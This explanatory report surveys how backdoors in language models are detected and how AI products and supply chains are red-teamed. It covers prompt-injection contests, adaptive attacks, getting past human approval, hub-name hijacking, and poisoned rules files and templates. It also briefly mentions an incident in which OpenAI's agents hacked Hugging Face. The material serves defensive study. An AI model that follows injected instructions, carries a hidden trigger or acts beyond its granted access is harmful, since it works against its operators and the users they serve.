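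They are least hopeful about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, suggests that this is too pessimistic for simple backdoors. It relies on three patterns that Microsoft found in backdoored language models. The trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention, the model tends to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison it, and approximate versions of the trigger often work as well. The scanner collects those fragments and ranks pieces of them as possible triggers. It needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the backdoor and no further training.

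*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable on six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, because the output varied.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a one-in-18 chance of raising none on all 13. Even a much lower rate could be a problem for a hub. If 10 out of 10,000 uploaded models had backdoors and the scanner caught nine of them, a false-alarm rate of only 1% would mean that it also flagged about 100 clean models, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. A retailer checking one model would have time to investigate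 an alarm, but a hub might soon start ignoring them.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the leakage, not the whole scanner, but the result is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the method works best on backdoors with fixed responses and may miss other types.

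A scanner's error rates can depend heavily on which of its labels count as alarms. *Neural Sentinel*, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Counting only "backdoored" as an alarm gives a detection rate of 80% with no false alarms. Counting "suspicious" as well raises detection to 100%, but makes every clean model a false alarm. These 22 models were also used during development, so results on new models may well be worse.

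Weight analysis has improved for small language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. Khilar fixed the rule before applying it to new trigger designs, which makes the result more convincing than a score on development data. But the models were tiny by current standards (one had 360 million parameters), and the rule failed on models that Khilar trained to resist it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports a weaker result for another detector, TRACE, which needed known backdoored models for comparison. TRACE scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of backdoored models from clean ones.

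Hughes and colleagues assume a tester who has the model's parameters and knows what kind of harm to look for, but does not know the trigger or have the training data. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each one produced the harm. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, whereas a real tester would first have to think of it. The experiment therefore shows only how well a trigger stands out once it is on the list.

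There were also many false leads. In one model, trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Three automated methods that search for effective inputs never found the planted trigger and mostly turned up ordinary jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards without any backdoor. A further check on how each input interacts with the model's parameters removed most of these false leads. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, which is fair, though a buyer might have to reject many badly trained models on that basis.

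A scanner can also watch for the moment a backdoor activates, which is close to the task Christiano and colleagues set their defender. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes recognised imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with a score above 0.99 on the scale used for TRACE, but nobody had built those models to fool a probe. In the UK game, the red team could prepare for probes, and the harmless habits it had planted set off false alarms.

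### What access the testers needed

The table lists the studies that report how often testers found planted flaws. The percentages are not directly comparable because some testers had to recognise a bad model, some had to describe its behaviour and some had to find the trigger.

| Study | Models | What the testers had | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | 5 | Parameters, but no permission to train | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
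| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56, with 70 billion parameters | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same 56 | Chat and free text continuation | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed outputs | 54, with up to 14 billion parameters | Model files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 22 | Model files | 4 of 5 | 0 or 17 of 17, depending on the label |
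| Hughes and colleagues | 28 settings, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Parameters, the type of harm, and a list containing the trigger | Ranked first in 14 of 28 | Many, varying by model |

Black-box testing worked best on flaws that affected a broad range of conversations, as in most of AuditBench, because an investigator who asks enough varied questions will eventually notice that a model tends to flatter. All the successful searches for a specific trigger used the model's files or parameters, and the triggers were also easier to find because they were short, fixed or tolerant of variation. Access did not guarantee success, since the investigators in the UK game could inspect the models' internals and still accused every benign one.

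The retailer is in a fairly good position with its base model because it has the files, knows that wrongful refunds are the harm to look for, and can run a scanner before and after fine-tuning. If it had rented a commercial model, it could not use any of the file-based scanners. Even some of AuditBench's black-box tools might be unavailable, since a commercial chat service may not let customers write the start of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text. The retailer would then depend on the provider's tests.

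### Whether real attackers would plant similar flaws

Researchers often plant backdoors that produce gibberish, a fixed sentence or a flipped label, partly because these results are easy to score. A criminal would more likely want something like the refund backdoor, which produces a fluent, plausible reply containing one wrong decision. Hughes and colleagues say the backdoors they built are not the most worrying kind. They think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words.

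The way researchers plant flaws may also make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so a flaw that developed more gradually could be harder to audit. Their results support the concern. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The two types had the same planted behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models to adopt and hide them.

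Making a backdoor harder to detect can also make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues tried to train backdoors that left fewer signs on ordinary inputs. For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, this cut the average success rate from about 39% to 9%. Every attempt on one 8-billion-parameter model failed and badly damaged its general ability. Backdoors that changed a model's tone had a higher success rate, about 68% excluding the runs on that model.

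These findings are hard to check against real attacks because there is no well-documented criminal case of poisoned parameters. A criminal who copied a published method would probably leave much the same traces as the researchers did, so the scanners' reported detection rates are a reasonable guide to how likely his backdoor is to be detected. The rates are a poor guide when an attacker downloads the scanner and keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

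## Competitions and comparisons of human and automated testers

After its launch, the retailer's chatbot keeps reading delivery notes, emails and tracking results written by other people, and any of these could contain a prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) lists emails, webpages, tool responses and code repositories as places where an outsider might plant instructions. An attacker who controls such text needs no access to the model or the retailer's network.

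Several large competitions have tested this kind of attack. Unlike researchers who plant backdoors, contest organisers do not know how many flaws there are to find, so they can only observe how the number of findings changes as more people make more attempts, with or without automation.

### The 2025 agent competition

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack simulated agents running on 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. Across 44 scenarios, contestants had to make the agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest and helped judge it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and caused over 62,000 violations, and that every model failed repeatedly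 in every scenario.

Those totals imply that about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues instead divide successes by user sessions, for an average of 12.7%. By their measure, instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions that contestants typed directly to the agent. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of attack did not always have the same goals. Even so, the retailer should probably worry more about text that arrives through the courier's tool than about what customers type.

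Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Zou and colleagues replayed 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the models failed in 20–60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts most models failed in nearly all of them. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were the most likely to work on others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, with little changed except the request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 62,000 violations therefore represent far fewer than 62,000 weaknesses, and a company can't assume that an attack that works on one model will fail on another from the same developer.

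### The contests that followed

Gray Swan's next big agent contest, in late 2025, covered only prompt injections placed in outside data. Contestants controlled one piece of text, such as part of an email or a file in a code repository, and had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

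For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. They may still have been running out of new ideas, because the organisers removed only exact copies before counting, and a reworded attack counted again. On some models, successes jumped after contestants found an approach that worked and reused it. One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found four other groups like this, three of which also came from one person each.

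This suggests that a contest benefits more from varied testers than from more testers. A hundred more contestants who work the same way would add many successful attacks but few new ideas, while one person with an unusual approach could expose a weakness in most of the models.

The choice of target also matters. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. A red team that practises on a weak model can therefore succeed hundreds of times and learn almost nothing about a stronger one.

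The retailer can't download the best attacks and try them on its chatbot, because the organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to government institutes in the UK and the US. Withholding the stronger attacks is a sensible precaution, and the organisers offer to run their larger benchmark on request, but the public has only the weakest part of the collection.

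Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a sponsor of the newest contest. That contest began in October, has $300,000 in prizes and tests agents together with the software that companies run them in. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks the pool of capable and willing testers has shrunk (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer in the company's original arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacks on agents take more technical skill. If Fredrikson is right, lower success rates in later rounds may partly reflect a shortage of good attackers.

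### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on earlier systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested with fixed sets or fairly weak automated attackers. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, 2% of the attacks in a fixed set had succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted attacks. Participants in a contest of over 500 people also beat every defence it included.

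Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. Most of their attacks could not have worked against it, because the text could no longer change what the agent did. They note that this approach suits only some tasks and makes agents less useful. It might suit the retailer's parcel queries, because the chatbot can plan its steps, looking up the order and reporting its status, before it reads the courier's reply.

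Test sets also go out of date quickly. OpenAI researchers replayed the human attacks from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest on GPT-5.6, released the following summer, and the model resisted all of them. The set can therefore no longer distinguish GPT-5.6 from a more robust successor. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also had their automated attacker, GPT-Red, adapt to GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, and report a success rate below 4%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better.

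Contests avoid this problem because people adapt, but their success rates don't reliably measure how well a defence works. In one scenario in Nasr and colleagues' contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a filter and 23.8% with one. The people who attacked the filtered version were probably more skilled or had already practised, since the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool.

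### People compared with programs

Three comparisons of human and automated attackers produced very different results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed attacks on 30 puzzles on Crucible, a public practice site. Nasr and colleagues compared their contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest.

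| Comparison | What the percentage counts | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Puzzles solved, counting each person separately | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Scenarios beaten by all contestants together | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Scenarios beaten by the best individual | 75% | 69% |
| OpenAI | Scenarios beaten, as OpenAI describes it | 13% | 84% |

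Seven employees of Dreadnode, the company that runs the site, wrote the Crucible study, so they had a commercial interest in the subject. Their data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people, but their method of sorting the attempts makes the result hard to interpret. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and used software to classify unclear cases. Someone who gave up after five tries therefore usually counted as a manual tester. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight, so persistence alone could explain much of the gap. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled to begin with.

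In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, humans scored 100% because each scenario was beaten by at least one of the many contestants. The automated search had a single run of up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. One run of the search was thus roughly as good as a strong individual but clearly worse than the contestants as a group. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its score.

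OpenAI's figure of 13% for people should be read with more caution. It is probably an average over individual attacks rather than the share of scenarios that contestants could beat collectively, because in the original contest they collectively beat even the most robust model in 35% of the scenarios. Contestants had also divided their efforts among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the second of the two main waves. GPT-Red concentrated on that one model and could try out attacks on it before submitting one.

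GPT-Red is still much stronger than the programs of 2025. Even GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human average without being able to test its attacks first. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An agent with a refund function could fail in a similar way.

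Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack. In all three comparisons, people had already chosen the target and defined success. A program can search a scenario thoroughly once somebody has described it, but none of these results shows that it would have found the courier's tool if the retailer had left it off the diagram. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for using automation to support human judgement, partly because red teaming has no standard measure of success, as the four rows of the table illustrate.

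### More findings or more kinds of finding

Developers often train models on the attacks that red teams find, but a larger collection of attacks may not produce a safer model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two automated attackers, which attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other failed in 11.

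A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried. He and colleagues think the attackers found something that worked and then reworded it thousands of times, because their training mainly rewarded success. In early trials, GPT-Red also often settled on a narrow class of attacks when OpenAI trained it against a single model. Training it against many models made its attacks more varied.

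*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes that testers report coverage alongside the success rate. It uses PIATLAS, a list of 34 prompt-injection techniques in six classes, which is separate from MITRE's ATLAS. A technique counts as covered only if at least one attack using it succeeds. This is stricter than counting every technique tried, so a very robust model will produce low coverage however thorough the testers are.

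A search with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. In an earlier study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search that kept exploiting what worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Fixed tests also have gaps, since the usual benchmarks for agents include only two to four of the six PIATLAS classes. Even an adaptive attacker can neglect a good technique. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker could use only one particular technique.

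Damianakis and Psounis built a program that works through the whole list. It succeeded with over 90% of the techniques against an open Qwen model, while none of the other attackers they ran exceeded 65%. The comparison favours their program because the same list guides its search and determines its score. The comparison still shows that attackers built mainly to succeed leave much of the list unused.

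An automated tester can also cover everything on a list without finding every weakness. The tester in *AutoRedClaw* (2026) covered all nine risk categories and all 12 attack strategies on the paper's own list within its first 500 successes. After that, it could add only new combinations of the two. Successes cost at most $0.10 each on average, so the tester could cheaply produce thousands more without raising either count. A retailer that saw full coverage in such a report would still need to find out who chose the categories and strategies.

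### How the text got there

Contestants start with their text already in front of the agent. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, they wrote in one preset place, could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

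Real suppliers have options that the contestants lacked. A hostile courier could alter several replies over several days, or change the tracking tool itself. The attacker in the Postmark case changed the tool's code and did not need to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues barred GPT-Red from such changes, reasoning that someone who controls a webpage does not control the search tool that fetches it. That rule is reasonable for studying prompt injection, but it excludes attackers who control the tool. PIATLAS classifies attacks by how their text is constructed, not by how it arrives.

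The retailer can therefore use these contests to learn how its chatbot might behave once a supplier passes on malicious text, but not how easily someone could take over the courier's tool or whether its own engineers would notice a bad update. To measure those, organisers would have to let contestants offer packages, models and tools to a mock company and count how many it installed. The Multics team tried something similar with a single trap door, and had to wait for the manufacturer to ship it. An attempt on a chatbot takes seconds, which may be why contests have collected millions of those instead.

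## Reports from red-team exercises on real systems

A company's own red team, unlike a contestant, can test a whole working product, including the parts from suppliers. Outside researchers can test model hubs and coding tools that thousands of companies share. Some of these teams and researchers have published their findings.

### Microsoft's 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts by a company team, covering over 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out on more than 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (assistants built into other software). The apps and features, plugins and copilots, about three quarters of the total, were systems built around a model,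 where outside components matter most.

The team describes each finding under five headings and uses technique names from ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. The table shows one of the five published case studies under these headings.

| Heading | Meaning | A video-processing product |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An application that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A malicious user |
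| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The attacker's goals, methods and exact steps | Reconnaissance, initial access and privilege escalation |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests for him |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Higher privileges than the user should have |

The weakness came from an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free video and audio program. A user could upload a malicious file to reach internal resources normally closed to outsiders. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation should limit the damage from any others.

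The model played no part in this attack, so testing the model alone would have missed it. All three techniques in the team's record come from ATT&CK. Neither the supplier nor anyone else had tampered with FFmpeg. The product's developers had not installed a secure version that the supplier had already released. A version check would probably have found the problem with much less effort, but it would not have shown what an attacker could do with it in this product.

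### What the team learned

One of the eight lessons Bullwinkel and colleagues draw is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Some published attacks use a model's internals to calculate an input that will produce a chosen output. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. The team found that simple methods often worked as well or better. One model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the instructions appeared in an image.

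The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a product. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections to discover and then run a product's internal functions, which gave them private user data.

The team also matches its tests to what a model can do. A small model that cannot read an encoded message cannot obey an instruction hidden in one, so there is little point in testing for it. Larger models are better at following instructions, including malicious ones. If the retailer switched to a more capable base model, it might therefore introduce weaknesses that were rightly left out of its earlier tests.

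Microsoft's red team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks, runs them and scores the answers. People still choose which risks to test. They also judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team found language models to be less reliable judges.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect this work ever to be finished. They aim to use repeated rounds of testing and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Meanwhile, they advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, which is another reason for the retailer's payment system to check refunds itself.

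Microsoft's red team leaves repairs to the product teams, which may be why only one of the five case studies, the FFmpeg case, includes a fix.

### Exercises on model hubs

Outside researchers have tested public model hubs, a part of the supply chain that Microsoft's case studies don't cover. In the PoisonGPT exercise of July 2023, Mithril Security's researchers set out to show how easily an altered model could reach users. They needed only an open model's files and a Hugging Face account. They planted a false fact in the model and uploaded it under a name that resembled the real developer's. MITRE notes that users could have downloaded the model and spread misinformation, but doesn't report how many did. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers revealed the exercise.

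The researcher who impersonated organisations on Hugging Face a month later did not need an altered model at first, because employees joined the false accounts and brought their own models. A scanner would have found nothing wrong at that stage, since the models were genuine. MITRE's summary does not give the number of organisations or employees involved, or mention any fix. For the poisoned ClawdBot add-on, by contrast, its author counted 16 people who ran it.

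In an exercise published in September 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what happens after a developer deletes a Hugging Face account. Somebody else could register the same name and publish a malicious model at the old address. Any program that still requested the model by name could then receive the replacement. The same could happen to a model that had moved to a new owner if the original owner's account was later deleted.

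Unit 42 demonstrated the attack, which substitutes a different model under the same name, through the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It ran its own code in the environments where the replacement models were deployed. It also found reusable names in open-source code, documentation and example notebooks, so a company could be exposed without visiting Hugging Face. MITRE's summary lists no fix. To protect itself, a company would have to tie its software to one particular version of the model or keep its own copy, since checking the spelling would not help when the name is correct.

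### Coding assistants and build systems

Suppliers' text can also affect software while developers are writing it. Coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read instructions on how to write code from "rules files", which developers often share. In March 2025 Pillar Security showed that hidden text in a rules file could make an assistant add vulnerabilities to the code it produced. MITRE describes spreading such a file through public repositories as something the researchers could have done, so the exercise is evidence of how the assistants behave, but not of how many developers would adopt a malicious file.

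Cursor's makers considered the risk the users' responsibility, while GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden characters. A company that uses both products would need to know that their protection against the same risk differs.

Other researchers have tested libraries that connect models to the rest of an application, like the retailer's orchestration library. A university team found 20 flaws across 11 of these libraries. The flaws could let an attacker run code on the host computer, and the team demonstrated them in applications on the public internet. In May 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers described a similar flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

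The Defender researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets an AI agent work on comments and proposed changes in a code repository. It runs as part of a build system, which automatically assembles, checks and publishes software when a developer changes it. Build systems often hold passwords and keys, so an attacker who controls one may be able to reach everybody who installs the software. The researchers examined the action's code and attacked it in a workflow they had set up themselves. Text posted by an outsider could make the agent reveal a secret key, because the protection covered only some of the agent's functions.

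Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix six days later. MITRE's summary is unusually complete and records the access involved, the affected part, both dates and the fix. The experiment used a laboratory workflow, so it doesn't show how many companies were exposed or whether anyone had already exploited the flaw.

### Agents and outside experts

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of tests of deployed agents by the company's red team. The update adds seven kinds of failure to a list from April 2025, and two of them directly concern suppliers. One is a compromised plugin, tool or prompt template that changes an agent's behaviour through ordinary language, with no malicious code. The other is abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models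 to tools. Microsoft advises companies to treat tool descriptions as code, fix the version of each one and monitor it for changes.

The testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. People grew tired of approving requests, or approved a series of small steps that were harmful only in combination. In several engagements, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, even though no one had done more than start the agent. Testers could often learn which tools an agent had by asking it, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on such details.

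None of these results involves a compromised supplier. For the supplier categories, Microsoft cites publicly known vulnerabilities and malicious plugins, although it also says its operational data justified all seven additions. Evidence that malicious plugins exist gives a buyer reason to worry about them, but it does not show that Microsoft's red team can catch one.

In July 2026 Microsoft started paying for more outside help through its External Red Team Alliance, announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). The company has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests. Microsoft's reasoning is that no internal team knows every language, region and technical field in which a model might fail.

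The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not decide what the laboratories study or require them to produce anything for its products. The gifts are also small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which would make the total $450,000 if every laboratory received the same. Microsoft lists attacks on AI systems among the research areas, but does not mention supply chains or say what the specialists may publish about the products they test. The alliance could make Microsoft's testing more varied, but it has not yet shown results.

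### The missing numbers

These reports show that somebody could reach a weakness, but they provide much less information about how common such weaknesses are or how good the testers are at finding them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies represent about one in 16 of their operations, and they don't show how many operations found nothing serious. Only one case study, on gender bias in an image generator, includes a sample size. The team generated 50 images for each prompt, but published four of them and no proportions.

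The 2026 update has the same problem, because Microsoft reports that testers exploited some weaknesses at "high frequency" or "very high frequency" without giving the number of attempts. It also says the tests falsified some of its earlier predictions, but its announcement does not identify them. Knowing which predictions failed might have helped other teams decide which tests to drop.

Some older entries in ATLAS contain even less information. MITRE describes two Microsoft exercises from 2020 in a couple of sentences each, without references, and identifies the targets only as an internal Azure service and a new product. The second summary describes what the testers meant to do but not whether it worked.

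Companies choose what to publish and have obvious reasons to prefer flaws they have already fixed, so their reports may make a product look safer than it is. Outside researchers often have an incentive to make products look less safe, since many work for firms that sell protection against the attacks they publicise. The ATLAS collection is selective in another way. Its July 2026 file organises its 50 exercises by the techniques that testers used, so a test in which every attack failed would contribute little.

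*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a laboratory study, reports that attacks on agent tools succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs with four models. Attacks using poisoned tools succeeded less often, in 22.6% of runs. After the tools' defences were strengthened, the number of findings from a review of their bill of materials fell from 27 to 16. These were test systems, so the percentages may not apply to a working product with other safeguards.

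Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws in real products. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers in the year to June 2026. Microsoft had extended the programme to open-source dependencies and third-party code, which makes it relevant to supply chains. But the count includes only successful reports, and nobody knows how many researchers examined a component and found nothing.

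Outsiders also know little about what red teams leave out. After four supply-chain incidents at three leading AI developers in 2026, VentureBeat argued that red teams test the model but not the build pipeline. In one incident, a software worm compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees the day after the company launched a cybersecurity initiative.

The incidents only weakly support VentureBeat's claim. An incident can happen even after a team has tested the pipeline, because the team may miss the flaw or the company may not have had time to fix it. OpenAI was already strengthening its build pipeline after an earlier attack. The Defender researchers' work on Claude Code shows that some teams do test build systems. VentureBeat may still be right about the general pattern, but the companies would have to publish what their tests covered to settle the question.

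### Secrecy as the price of access

Companies have a serious argument for keeping red-team findings secret. Testers with deep access may read source code, use internal accounts and learn about unfixed flaws. If a company expected all of this to become public, it would give testers less access, and they would find less. Secrecy is especially important for shared components, because publishing a flaw in one product may expose every other product that contains the same component. Even *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which warns that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", accepts that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors.

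The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding the details of an attack, at least until suppliers have repaired the flaw. It is a weaker reason for withholding the number of red-team operations, the share that found something serious or the kinds of component tested. An attacker might learn something from a list of untested parts, but a company could publish broad categories instead, or wait a year before publishing the details.

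An investigation at OpenAI shows that outsiders can work under confidentiality and still describe the limits of their work. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. It was an inquiry after the event, not a red-team exercise. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published the dates they covered and named related events they had left out of scope, including a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

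A company's red team could add a similar statement to its reports without revealing an attack. Its members might find this harder than METR's staff did, because they would be describing gaps in their own employer's testing.

Companies could also share results privately. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a MITRE scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data about real AI incidents, much as the aviation industry does. A similar exchange for red-team exercises could include unsuccessful ones. It would help its members most, and a small retailer outside it might still not see the results.

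Governments may be able to make red-team tests easier to compare. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced work with NIST on more systematic and reproducible adversarial tests, with shared datasets and workflows. A second team could then repeat a test and count the failures itself. Outsiders can't do that with the five case studies from Microsoft's red team, because Microsoft does not name the products.

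## Attacks and malicious models found in public supply chains

Anyone can inspect the files on a public model hub. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. A repository is a set of files that one account publishes together. Düzgün ran the scan on 26 November 2026 for a security project called Malspark and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day.

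### What the scan could and could not find

All five were GGUF files, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's parameters and a chat template, the short program that assembles the text the model reads. Düzgün's tool looks for templates with hidden instructions and for extra data after the parameters, in a part of the file that ordinary software never reads. Neither check requires running the model or information about how the model should behave.

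An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file ended with a Windows remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. The template made the model begin its replies with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template gave the agent instructions to download and run a script.

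These checks can't reveal a backdoor in the parameters. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean copy of a suspicious file, but it leaves the parameters unchanged, so a model trained to approve improper refunds would still approve them. A backdoor scanner could look for such behaviour, but it would probably raise too many false alarms to be very useful across a whole hub.

The total of 3.27 million repositories also makes malicious models look rarer than they may be. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, the only format in which Mir2k's method of hiding a program works. Five malicious models are one in 655,000 of all the repositories, but one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files.

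Neither figure is a rate of compromise, partly because a one-day scan covers only what is online that day. If malicious models stayed up for five days on average, having five online at any one time would mean about one new model a day, or 365 a year. If they stayed up for 50 days, the same count would mean only about 36 a year. These numbers are only illustrative, since just two accounts were behind all five models, but they show that a single count is a poor guide to how many new malicious models are uploaded each year.

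The count also leaves out other kinds of abuse, such as web pages that can do harm without containing a model. A week later, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on pages that steered visitors towards password-stealing software.

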